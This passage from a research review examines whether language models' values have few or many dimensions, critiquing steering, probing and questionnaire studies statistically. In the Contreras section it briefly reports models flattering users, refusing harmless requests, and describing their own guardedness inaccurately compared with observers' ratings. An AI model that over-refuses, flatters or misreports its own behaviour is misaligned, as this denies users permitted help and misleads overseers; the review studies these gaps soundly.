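If the circle reflects something the model uses, steering the model towards one value should also affect the others, and the effect should depend on their distance around the circle. Abootorabi's team tested this by giving the base models a choice between the value-laden answer and the neutral one. They steered towards each value in turn and recorded how the choices changed on questions about the other 19, which produced 380 effects.

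Because some values are easier to steer than others, and some questions are easier to influence, the team subtracted the average effect for each value and each question, then grouped the remaining effects by the distance between values. A score of 1 means the effect declined at every step from neighbouring values to opposite ones. The four methods based on activation differences scored between 0.33 and 0.83 on Qwen3.5-9B, and between 0.43 and 0.99 on Llama 3.1 8B. The methods optimised on behaviour scored between 0.08 and 0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama.

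This is better evidence than the similarities alone, because it concerns what the model chose. It doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that steering towards a value suppresses the opposite one. Because the team subtracted the averages, some effects had to be negative. A negative number for conformity after steering towards self-direction could mean that conformity rose by less than other values did.

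The test questions also came from the same collection of arguments. If a question about power used an argument that crowdworkers had also labelled with achievement, steering towards achievement would help the model for a reason that has little to do with how the model relates the two values. The team did not repeat the steering test on the items that favoured single labels.

### The part that moral concerns share

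Abootorabi's team removed the common component before making any comparisons, but Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured it in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*. The study used six moral foundations (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and three OLMo base models with 1.5 to 7.3 billion parameters.

For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on 32 pairs of sentences, each pairing a sentence that had moral content with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The cosine similarities between the probes would be close to 1 if the model had a single detector for moral content, and close to 0 if the six foundations were unrelated.

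In the smallest model, the average similarity between the moral directions was about 0.26. Six probes for other properties, such as tense, sentiment and formality, averaged only 0.013, although they were built with the same method and were just as accurate. The moral directions therefore share something that an arbitrary set of concepts doesn't, but they are far from identical.

A short calculation shows how much they share. If k directions of equal length all have a similarity of c with one another, the first principal component, taken before centring, holds a share of the variance equal to

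(1 + (k − 1)c) / k

With six directions and a similarity of 0.26, the first component holds 38%, which matches what Reblitz-Richardson found. The other five hold about 12% each, so all six are needed to reach a threshold of 90%, and the effective rank is 6. For six directions with a similarity of 0.97, roughly that of the harmfulness probes in Llama 3.1 8B, the same formula gives 98% for the first component, so the effective rank is 1.

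The paper centred the directions before counting and reports five effective dimensions at every layer. Six centred directions can't have more than five dimensions, and six random ones would also have five. The result therefore rules out a single moral axis but doesn't show that the model organises the foundations in any particular way.

Reblitz-Richardson also shows how an experiment's design can make unrelated concepts look alike. The average similarity between probes for six non-moral concepts rose to 0.53 when they all used the same 40 neutral statements instead of a matched sentence for each example. Sharing harmless prompts probably explains some of the agreement among Shah and colleagues' harmfulness probes too, though their similarity was much higher, at 0.97.

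The shared part of the moral directions may reflect emotion rather than morality. Sentences about cruelty or betrayal are also emotionally charged, and the comparison set had only one probe for sentiment. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that separating the two would require a set of emotional but non-moral concepts.

### Whether the foundations fall into two groups

Moral foundations theory puts care, fairness and liberty in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of these two groups. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which belong to different groups.

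The test was too weak to be conclusive. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect result would have had a p-value of .10. The observed p-values in the smallest model were .40 or higher, which doesn't support the theory but can't rule out a small effect.

Abootorabi's team did find some grouping, using a slightly different list of foundations. When they computed directions as differences in means, directions within a group had cosine similarities about 0.10 higher than directions from different groups, in both Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. But there are only 15 ways to divide six foundations into a group of two and a group of four, as they did, so a permutation test could not have given a p-value below about .07. Testing this prediction properly would take more foundations, or several distinct concerns within each one.

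Two further results suggest that the directions depend heavily on the texts behind them. Reblitz-Richardson recalculated the six directions from 30 published vignettes. For each foundation, the new direction had a similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21 to the original one, whereas the new directions for different foundations had an average similarity of at least 0.42 to one another. A direction for care could therefore resemble a direction for loyalty from the same texts more than a direction for care from other texts. Using only five vignettes per foundation and one shared set of neutral texts exaggerates this contrast but may not fully explain it.

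In the other test, Reblitz-Richardson clustered the model's activations on moral sentences without using the foundation labels. The clusters barely matched the foundations, with an agreement of 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A probe trained to find the foundations can do so, but they aren't the main way the activations differ.

### Moral dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson also tested how models represent conflicts between foundations, using 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. A separate probe for each of the 15 pairs learned to tell the dilemmas from neutral texts.

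If a dilemma were the sum of its two foundations, its direction would lie in the plane that contains their two directions. On average, about 12% of the squared length of each dilemma's direction lay in that plane, compared with 4.4% for planes formed by two unrelated foundations. The model's representation of a dilemma is therefore related to the concerns at stake, and in nearly every case the two foundations contributed about equally.

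Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remaining 88% as a representation of the conflict itself, which the model has not yet resolved. There are simpler explanations for much of it. The dilemmas were short stories while the sentences about single foundations were plain statements, and the paper finds that this difference in style affects the directions. Each dilemma probe was also trained on only 16 pairs of texts, so random error could make up a good part of its direction. The equal contributions don't show that the model is undecided, because the probes were trained to recognise the dilemmas and didn't measure what the model would choose.

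### What instruction tuning does to the arrangement

Every method in the Qwen3.5-9B comparison matched the circle less well after instruction tuning. Abootorabi's team sees a possible conflict between training a model as an assistant and keeping a rich representation of values. If that conflict exists, the low counts from refusal experiments could reflect a simple structure produced by the training, because most of those experiments use instruction-tuned models.

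One detail of the same results suggests a milder change. With sparse autoencoder features, closely related values were more similar on average than values from opposing groups, by 0.395 in the base model and 0.393 after tuning. The broad oppositions stayed the same, while the finer order became less accurate. With the difference in means, however, the gap fell from 0.39 to 0.26.

The team compared only one base model with its tuned version, so the drop could be specific to Qwen. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven such pairs in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They calculated a direction for each of five moral foundations and measured how well it picked out Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation. All five directions did better than guessing in all seven base models, though the weakest did only slightly better.

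The effect of instruction tuning varied. It made the directions in Qwen2.5-7B less effective for all five foundations, and most changes in the larger Qwen models were small declines. But it made the care direction in Llama 3.1 8B and the sanctity direction in Mistral 7B much more effective. Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed. The improvements are more convincing than the declines because Yu and colleagues measured each change at the layer where the base model had done best, which puts the tuned model at a disadvantage.

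The model families split the same way when Yu's team steered them along each direction and recorded their answers to a moral foundations questionnaire. Instruction tuning made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive to steering, but it made Llama 3.1 8B more than three times as responsive and Mistral 7B about twenty times as responsive.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports that instruction tuning left the arrangement of emotions almost unchanged in five of six model families. The exception was Gemma 3 1B, whose base version barely distinguished between emotions and which seems to have acquired most of its structure during instruction tuning.

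These studies measured different things, as Yu's team tested whether each foundation could be recognised, not whether the foundations were correctly arranged. But together they make it unlikely that instruction tuning always flattens a model's representation of values. The effect seems to depend on the developer's training methods. Nobody has yet checked whether the match with Schwartz's circle declines outside the Qwen family.

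### Different kinds of good that some models confuse

A model can distinguish care from loyalty and still miss distinctions that people find obvious. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models keep moral value apart from grammatical correctness and price. They wrote 68 sentences in which moral and grammatical quality varied independently, so that some described a kind act in broken English and others a cruel act in perfect English. People and models rated each sentence separately for morality and grammar.

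People had no trouble with this, and their two sets of ratings had a correlation of only .05. The correlation was .58 for GPT-3.5, .46 for Qwen2.5 7B and .33 for Gemma 2 9B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave 9.29 to a sentence about using savings to pay for clean water, but −3.77 to an equally grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop.

A second set of sentences mentioned an object, such as a watch, in the background of a good or bad act. When Qwen rated the objects on their own, its price ratings had a correlation of .78 with the real prices. When the objects appeared in the sentences, its price ratings had a correlation of .73 with how moral people found the act, and only .24 with the real price. Price and grammar, in turn, had little effect on its moral ratings.

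Cho's team then removed the direction for moral value from Qwen's activations. The correlation between Qwen's moral judgements and people's fell from .92 to .68, while its ratings of grammar improved. A stronger intervention, which reversed the moral part of the activations, raised the correlation between its price ratings and real prices from .20 to as much as .55. Qwen therefore had better information about price than its answers showed, and moral content was interfering with its price ratings.

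These results support part of the low-dimensional view, because in some models a general sense of good and bad affects judgements where people would ignore it. But the results also count against that view, because the team could remove the moral influence and leave the other judgement intact, which would be impossible if the model had only one scale of goodness.

The confusion may be a weakness of older and smaller models. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept morality and grammar about as separate as people did. Instruction tuning can't be the only cause, because Cho and colleagues also found overlapping directions in the base versions of the three open models.

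### Causal graphs of values

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, studied how changing one value affects others. They had Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B answer questions about 17 values while playing different people, such as an energy manager with a given personality type. They also strengthened individual sparse autoencoder features. They then applied a standard algorithm to the resulting 2,525 sets of answers for each model to infer a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each value to the values it influences.

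The team compared these graphs with a reference graph meant to represent human values. They then changed the models' values again, using new roles and questions, and checked which graph better predicted the effects. The table shows how often a value changed when each graph predicted a change and when it predicted none.

| Model and intervention | Model's own graph: change predicted | Model's own graph: no change predicted | Reference graph: change predicted | Reference graph: no change predicted |
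|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, roles | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2B, features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, roles | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, features | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' values are structured very differently from human values. The reference graph did predict changes in the models' values badly. In all four rows, values changed less often when it predicted a change than when it didn't.

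But no human data went into that graph. GPT-4o drew it from a list of the 17 values and an instruction to follow Schwartz's theory and common sense. Schwartz's theory doesn't specify which values cause changes in the others, and it doesn't include several items on the list, such as anxiety disorder, social cynicism and breadth of interest. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o's guesses about causes didn't fit two small models. It is unknown whether they would fit people, and a fair comparison would need a graph based on people's answers to the same questions.

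### Representing values and holding them

A circle of values in a model's activations may show only that the model has learned which values go together in people, not that its own values are arranged this way. Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who explain, defend and attack values, and they would predict that text poorly if they hadn't learned this. Similarly, a historian can explain why a medieval knight prized honour above comfort, and predict what he would do when the two conflicted, without sharing his priorities.

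Text alone is enough to produce the circle. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. They converted the 57 questions in Schwartz's questionnaire, subtracted the average of all 57 from each, and calculated how similar the nineteen values were to one another.

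The similarities correlated at .74 with those in human answers from 49 countries, accounting for 55% of the variance. On a map, the values formed a rough circle. The embedding models hadn't answered any of the questions, so the circle can't have come from their preferences. The questionnaire is available online and may have been in their training data, but Pellert and colleagues gave them no information about which questions belonged together.

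The 0.74 isn't directly comparable with the 0.51 that Abootorabi's team found, because one study compared its results with real human answers and the other with an ideal circle. Still, if the wording of a questionnaire can reproduce most of the human pattern, values aren't needed to explain a weaker resemblance in a language model's activations.

More fundamentally, the circle can't settle what a model values because it describes how values are related, not which ones take priority. A tyrant and a saint can agree that power is close to achievement and far from universalism, yet pursue completely different values. A model could reproduce the circle perfectly and have either person's priorities, or none at all.

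*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines a model's values as a stable structure of preferences that shows in its judgements across many contexts. To meet this definition, researchers who have mapped value directions in a model would also need to show that the model consistently favours some values over others, and that those directions help to produce its choices.

Steering is relevant to the second requirement. When Yu's team pushed models along the directions for loyalty, authority and sanctity, the models also answered a political question more conservatively, and those concerns are linked to conservatism in people too. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) similarly found that the directions shared by values models express unprompted and values they express on request form a circle, which suggests that the same representation serves both purposes. But steering shows only what happens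 when someone changes the activations, and many related opinions could change at once because the model is playing a different role, as an actor does with a new script.

Ablation gives better evidence of a model's values, because it can show what the model relies on when nobody has pushed it towards a value. Cho's team removed a moral direction that had helped Qwen judge actions as people do. But judging how others would rate an action isn't the same as caring about it, since a person may know what their neighbours will condemn and do it anyway.

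Someone who thinks models have values can reply that this standard is too strict. People also learn their values largely from what others say, and nobody can directly inspect whether a person cares about something. If a representation of fairness reliably led a model to act fairly, even when unfairness would serve its task better, it would function as a value does in a person. On this view, researchers still need to test whether models behave this way, which similarities between directions can't show.

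The reply works better for an assistant than for a base model. A base model will continue a speech by a pacifist or a general with values that suit the speaker. It has to represent both sets of values well, but there is no obvious reason it would favor either. Instruction tuning gives the model a more consistent character, and that character is the best candidate for something that holds values. Abootorabi's clearest circles came from base models, where it is hardest to say whose values they would be.

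## How many factors appear when models answer questionnaires

Researchers can use questionnaires to ask a model directly which values it puts first, which they can't learn from similarities between directions. This method is also the closest match to research on people, because researchers can give models the same questions and look for factors in the answers the same way.

The broadest study of this kind found one dominant component, which has little to do with values. Two others found five factors each, but the two sets are different.

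### One component across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, mental health, well-being and other subjects. They classed only 11 of the questionnaires as about values or attitudes. Each model saw one question at a time and had to reply with a single number.

The team looked for factors in the models' answers to each questionnaire, kept only the first, and scored every model on it. They then gave the 45 questionnaire scores equal variance and looked for principal components. The first component therefore explains 47.1% of the variance in these scores, which leave out whatever the other factors in each questionnaire measured. The team used one score per questionnaire to keep the analysis simple and to stop long questionnaires from counting for more than short ones.

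Even these summaries have more than one dimension. The first five components cover 74.0% of the variance. The published shares imply a participation ratio of about 4, compared with 1.63 for the misbehaviour that Domingues and colleagues measured. The first component's share is also only slightly above the 27% to 46% that Borg and Bardi found in people's value ratings.

Plisiecki's team interpret the component partly as how readily a model claims inner experience, and call it the "Pinocchio dimension". They tested this interpretation by asking the models to answer as a typical human. If the models' answers differ because only some models claim feelings, they should differ less when the models answer as someone else. The questions where the differences shrank most included several about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score that gave these questions the most weight correlated at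 .864 with the component.

Human raters then judged what agreeing with each of 289 questions would imply about a respondent. Agreement with questions about inner life tended to rise with the component (a correlation of .225), while agreement with questions that have a socially desirable answer tended to fall (−.385). A model that scores high on the component is therefore more likely to claim feelings and less likely to give the answer that makes it look good. But the six properties they rated explained only 22.1% of the variation between questions, so most of what the component measures is still unknown.

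The team suspects that developers produce this dimension by training models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. However, a simple company policy doesn't explain the scores, because two models from the same company scored very differently. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all 50 models.

A model that denies ever feeling dizzy could have any values, so this component is poor evidence that models have simple values. The team's separate analyses of each questionnaire are more relevant. In each analysis, the team kept only factors that were stronger than those in random data, but always kept at least one.

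| Questionnaire | Models with complete answers | Questions analysed | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's values | 35 | 30 | 3 |
| Moral foundations | 34 | 32 | 2 |
| Gavagai | 45 | 8 | 2 |
| HEXACO personality inventory | 31 | 100 | 30 |
| COPE (coping with stress) | 2 | 30 | 1 |

If models' answers resemble people's uncentred ratings, Schwartz's questions should produce three factors, two for the circle of values and one for the overall level of the ratings. The paper doesn't describe the three factors it found, so the match may be a coincidence. The Gavagai scale is another reason for caution, because it produced two factors even though psychologists designed it to measure nothing.

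The counts in the last two rows depend on the number of models tested. Centred answers from 31 models can't have more than 30 dimensions, and the personality inventory produced exactly 30. The coping questionnaire had answers from two models, so it could produce only one dimension.

### Five factors in how models describe their own behaviour

Questionnaires written for people may ask models about the wrong things. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested models on 300 new items about things assistants do, such as flattering users, refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted detail. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 described a situation and offered four responses. Each of the 25 models answered every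 item 30 times.

Contreras found five factors in the 240 statements:

- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness: caution, and refusing ambiguous requests
- boldness: being original, confident and opinionated
- verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help

Contreras's five factors explained 8.0%, 7.8%, 5.5%, 5.0% and 4.9% of the variance, so none dominates. Contreras analysed single statements and Plisiecki's team analysed whole questionnaires, which accounts for some of the difference between their results. Still, the difference suggests that Plisiecki's large component is partly due to how many of the questions were about feelings.

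Contreras's choice of five factors was partly a matter of judgment. A standard comparison with random data suggested 19, but Contreras judged that most of the extra factors reflected the method rather than real differences between models. Contreras then compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose the smallest. Fewer than five might also have worked, since across the 25 models, scores on guardedness and deference correlated at −.64, and scores on responsiveness and boldness at −.63.

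The factors were almost the same in the first and second halves of the 30 runs. This is evidence that the same 25 models answer consistently, but not that other models would produce the same factors. When Contreras left out each developer's models in turn, most of the factor structure remained. But leaving out OpenAI's four models lowered the verbosity factor's similarity to the original to .611, on a measure where psychologists treat .95 or more as a match.

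Contreras also tested whether models' behavior matches their questionnaire answers. The models responded to 20 ordinary requests, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses on the same five factors. The correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and people's ratings of it averaged .09 across the factors (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18).

Noisy ratings can't fully explain the mismatch between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of them. People's ratings had an average correlation of .51 with those of three language models acting as judges, so observers were detecting real differences. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, which people rated more reliably than any other quality. Their ratings of it had a correlation of −.14 with the models' self-descriptions. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average,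 while people rated it far more guarded than average.

Verbosity had the highest correlation, .40, though its confidence interval included zero. Models that described themselves as wordy hardly wrote more words (a correlation of .12).

Changing the form of the questions had a similar effect. Contreras wrote the statements and the situations to cover the same 12 tendencies, but a model's rank on one format was unrelated to its rank on the other, with an average correlation of −.07.

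Factors in human questionnaires are useful largely because they help predict what people do. Contreras's five factors describe a consistent way in which models talk about themselves, but four of them predict almost nothing about behaviour. Guardedness, the factor closest to refusal, is one of those four, so its presence among the five is weak evidence of how refusal relates to a model's other tendencies.

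### Five factors in what models write

One way to avoid relying on a model's self-description is to infer its values from its answers to ordinary questions. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, adapted the dictionary studies that psychologists use to find human values. They collected value words from text that models had written and removed near-duplicates, which left 123. They wrote one request for advice for each value and put all 123 requests to 33 models, with each model under 21 different instructions, giving 693 "subjects". Another language model scored every subject's answers for all 123 values.

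The team ran a principal component analysis of the scores. A plot of the components suggested five or six factors, and the team kept five because those were reliable. The first, social responsibility, covers 43 values, including equity, empathy and teamwork. Risk-taking covers 24, rule-following 15, self-competence six (including confidence and achievement) and rationality four (including objectivity and logic). The team dropped the remaining 31 values to get clearer factors.

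Ye and colleagues also scored the subjects on Schwartz's ten values. The table shows the correlations between the two systems, with Schwartz's values in the order of his circle of human values.

| Schwartz's value | Social responsibility | Risk-taking | Rule-following | Self-competence | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Stimulation | 0.04 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.31 | −0.10 |
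| Hedonism | −0.30 | 0.49 | −0.32 | 0.05 | −0.27 |
| Achievement | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Power | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Security | 0.32 | −0.78 | 0.62 | −0.06 | 0.21 |
| Conformity | −0.12 | −0.72 | 0.42 | −0.13 | 0.17 |
| Tradition | 0.19 | −0.57 | 0.36 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| Benevolence | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Universalism | 0.41 | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.47 |

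The two largest factors closely resemble the two axes of the circle of human values. Risk-taking rises with the openness values and falls with security, conformity and tradition. Social responsibility rises with benevolence and universalism and falls with power. Rule-following is roughly the opposite of risk-taking, and self-competence is close to achievement. Only rationality has no close equivalent in the circle, which Ye and colleagues see as a difference between models and people.

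This resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment's instructions partly produced it. Of the 21 instructions, 19 told the model to desire one of Schwartz's nineteen values, such as "obeying all rules and laws". Another told it to care about animals, and only one simply told it to be helpful. Much of the variation among the 693 subjects therefore came from instructions based on Schwartz's theory.

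The scoring could also have created some of the structure. One model judged the same answers for equity, equality and empathy, so if it tends to score these similarly, the scores will be correlated regardless of the answers' content. The paper reports that the model's judgements match psychologists' about 90% of the time, but high agreement on individual judgements doesn't rule out a bias shared across 123 of them.

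Ye's team argue that their five factors suit models better than Schwartz's values do. In a factor analysis, the five factors had a comparative fit index of .68, compared with .56 for Schwartz's four groups and .23 for his ten values. All three are well below the usual minimum of .90, and the five factors did slightly worse than the others on a second measure of fit.

A classifier using all five factors predicted which of two models was safer 87% of the time. It gave the factors weights of similar size, with social responsibility, rule-following and rationality counting towards safety and the other two against it. These weights are hard to interpret, though, because the factors overlap so much.

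### When one model's answers form the human circle

The studies so far compared models with one another or mixed several models together. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) looked for structure in the answers of one model at a time. They gave six models Schwartz's 57-question survey 300 times with each of five kinds of prompt, asking all the questions in one session each time. For each model and kind of prompt, they mapped how the nineteen values varied together across the 300 sessions and measured how far this map was from a map of Schwartz and Cieciuch's human data. A score of 0 would mean the maps were identical.

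| What the prompt told the model about who was answering | Distance from the human map |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| A title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| A short character sketch the model had written | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| One thing that matters to the person | 0.10 to 0.23 |

The last prompt, called value anchoring, worked best in nearly every case. It gave the model a single value, such as protecting nature, without specifying the other eighteen. The model rated that value highest, its neighbours on the circle nearly as high, and values further away lower. In every model except Gemma 2 9B, the ratings rose and fell in a wave around the circle.

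A wave of this kind is enough to produce the circle. Suppose the prompt names the value at angle φ, and the model rates the value at angle θᵢ as

cos(θᵢ − φ)

If the prompts are evenly spaced around the circle, the correlation between values i and j across all the sessions is

cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

which is the pattern for a perfect circle. The researchers supplied the differences between "people" by naming a different value each time. The model supplied the knowledge of which other values such a person would hold.

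Models do have that knowledge, and a few results show it even when the prompt doesn't mention values. Given only a title and a surname, Gemma 2 9B came within 0.12 of the human map at one setting, almost as close as with value anchoring. But these results are about the characters a model can play, not its own values.

In the first row of the table, the model answers without a role, which is closer to a test of the model itself. Rozen and colleagues conclude that models don't show human-like structure under these conditions. However, the models gave nearly the same answers every time, and answers that hardly vary can't show which values rise and fall together. A very steady person who took the survey 300 times would give a similar result. The models' answers to different questions about the same value were also inconsistent with each other, which is better evidence against a coherent set of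 values.

In this condition GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first and caring for people close to oneself 18th, whereas people ranked them 16th and first, respectively. Rozen and colleagues suspect that such answers are artefacts of the training data. They might also be sensible answers for an assistant, which has rules to follow but no family or friends.

The maps can't show how many dimensions a model's answers have, because the method always produces two-dimensional maps. They show only whether the values fall in the same places as they do for people.

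### Models next to 95,000 people

*Do LLMs Have Values?* compares models with people on a much larger scale. It gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, set in 625 scenarios that varied economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy. It converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values and did the same with the answers of about 95,000 people who had taken the survey.

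The study set in advance which questions counted for or against each value. It would have produced ten scores whatever the models answered, so it can't be used to tell how many factors models have. It is more useful for showing where models stand among people, and how much they differ.

Most models were further from even the closest country than any two national populations were from each other (the largest distance between two populations was 0.484). Nearly all of the gap (91.9%) came from a difference in average scores. Many leading models were closest to the roughly 10% of the human sample who score high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

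The paper also reports that models have a narrower range of values than people. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than any national population. But this compares the variation in one model's answers across many scenarios with the variation among thousands of people. If a single person answered the survey repeatedly, their answers would probably also vary less than a whole country's.

It is fairer to compare the spread of people with the spread of different models. On the study's maps, models from different companies lie close together, and the commercial ones are closest. People answered the survey without the scenarios, which complicates the comparison.

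If models do cluster in this way, factors based on the differences between them will miss most of what they share. This happened with Contreras's deference scale. All 25 models scored between 1.01 and 1.98 on a scale that goes up to 5, so they all firmly rejected the idea that they simply defer. The factor analysis captured only the small differences in how firmly they rejected it.

### Why a few dozen models are a poor sample

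Schwartz and Cieciuch had 53,472 respondents. Studies of models typically have a few dozen. *GYROval* (2026), for example, lists earlier studies of values with samples of 30 and 44.

Factor analysis relies on correlations, which are unreliable in small samples. In a sample of 25, two unrelated questions will still correlate above .40 or below −.40 about one time in 20. The equivalent cutoff is .28 with 50 respondents and less than .01 with 53,472. Contreras's 240 statements form 28,680 pairs, so even if none of them were related, more than 1,400 pairs would pass the .40 cutoff by chance in a sample of 25, and a factor analysis could easily find patterns among them.

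Asking each model more often doesn't make up for having few models. One of the studies that *GYROval* lists collected more than 50,000 answers, but from only 30 models. Repetition gives a better estimate of how each model answers without adding models to the sample. Ye's 693 subjects have the same weakness, because they are 33 models, each answering in 21 roles.

The models are also related to one another. The 50 in Plisiecki's study came from 16 developers and included three versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Survey researchers have a formula for this situation. If n respondents come in groups of m, and members of a group have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating an average they are worth about

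n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent respondents. Fifty models in families of three, with a correlation of .5 within each family, would be worth 25. The true figure is hard to know. Models from one company can be very different, as the two versions of GPT-5.4 were, while models from rival companies may have learned from much the same text. Contreras acknowledges that the 25 models in that study amount to fewer than 25 independent ones.

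A larger sample would fix the problem of chance correlations, but factors between models still might not exist inside any of them. Suppose that the rating model m gives to value i on run r is

bₘᵢ + wₘᵢᵣ

where b is the model's usual rating and w is how far it departs from that on this run. If the runs are independent, the covariance between the models' average ratings of values i and j over R runs is

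Cov(bᵢ, bⱼ) + Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ) / R

Scores on two values can covary because models differ from one another or because the values move together within a model. Averaging 30 runs of each model divides the within-model covariance by 30. This averaging is the standard way to make scores more reliable, but it removes most of the evidence about how values move together within one model. Contreras found almost the same five factors in averages as in single runs, which confirms that the factors describe differences between models.

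Two values can even be positively correlated across models but negatively correlated within one model. As an invented example, suppose that some developers put more effort into safety training than others, and that this makes their models both more honest and more cautious. Honesty and caution would then rise together across models, and a factor analysis would merge them into one dimension. But when a user asks one of these models for a frank opinion about a risky plan, the honest answer may be blunt and the cautious one vague, so within that model the two values would be separate and often opposed.

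## Whether the count depends on how behaviour is elicited

A model could have many values and still show only one or two dimensions if the prompts, response formats and comparisons drew out nothing else. If that explains the low counts, the count for a given model should change when researchers change how they elicit its answers. Rozen and colleagues changed the structure of models' answers by naming a value in the prompt, which brought it much closer to the circular structure of human values. But naming a value also changes which character the model plays, so a fairer test would keep the model and character the same and change only the questions or the answer format.

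### Agreeing with a question and with its opposite

Someone who tends to choose high numbers on a rating scale may agree both that they worry about things and that they keep their cool. Psychologists therefore mix forward-keyed questions, where agreeing counts towards a trait, with reverse-keyed ones, where agreeing counts against it. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) used this design to test whether models' scores differ because of their traits or because of how they use the scale.

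One study compared 56 instruction-tuned models' answers to a 300-question personality inventory with answers from 20,993 people. Forty-six of the models were open, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and ten were commercial models available in spring 2026. The inventory measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, with a fairly even mix of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed questions for each trait.

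Their response model treats the answer of respondent i to question j as

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where m is the midpoint of the scale, kⱼ is 1 for a forward-keyed question and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, θᵢ is the respondent's trait, bᵢ is their response bias and εᵢⱼ is noise. Over many questions the noise averages out, so the respondent's mean answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed questions are

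Fᵢ = θᵢ + bᵢ and Rᵢ = 2m − θᵢ + bᵢ

As an invented example, suppose a model answers four forward-keyed questions about neuroticism with 4, 4, 5 and 3, and four reverse-keyed ones with 4, 3, 4 and 3, on a scale from 1 to 5. The means are 4 and 3.5, and the midpoint is 3. Adding half the difference between the means to the midpoint gives the trait:

3 + (4 − 3.5)/2 = 3.25

Subtracting the midpoint from the average of the two means gives the bias:

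(4 + 3.5)/2 − 3 = 0.75

This model scores barely above the midpoint for neuroticism, but its answers lean three-quarters of a point towards high numbers. With only the forward-keyed questions, it would have scored 4, which is fairly anxious. With only the reverse-keyed questions, whose answers are flipped before scoring, it would have scored 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, which is on the calm side.

The same two means show what makes respondents differ from one another. The midpoint is a constant, so it doesn't affect the covariance:

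Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

The two cross terms, Cov(θ, b) and −Cov(b, θ), cancel. The correlation will be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with high forward means will have low reverse means, and positive if they differ mainly in bias, because both means will rise together. When trait and bias are unrelated and noise is negligible, bias accounts for a share of (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between F and R.

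The correlation ranged from −.69 for agreeableness to −.82 for neuroticism among people, and from +.61 for agreeableness to +.81 for extraversion among models. Bias therefore accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Five of the models gave the same number to every question, but excluding them only lowers the range for models to about 78–87%.

These are shares of the differences between respondents, so they don't show that each model has a large bias. The trait share would also be small if similar training had given the models similar traits, which may partly explain the commercial models' results. Their typical bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and roughly double on openness and extraversion, yet their forward and reverse means had a weak positive correlation. But ten models are too few to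 be sure. Trait scores across the full set of models were also near the midpoint, so the models don't seem to share a pronounced personality.

Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend wasn't significant for any trait. Some models favoured high numbers and others low ones, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the bias.

### How bias changes the number of dimensions

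A response bias can make one trait look like two dimensions. If respondents differ in both neuroticism and bias, their raw answers to a set of both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed neuroticism questions will vary in two independent ways. A bias can also make many traits look like one dimension if every question is forward-keyed and the bias raises or lowers all the answers.

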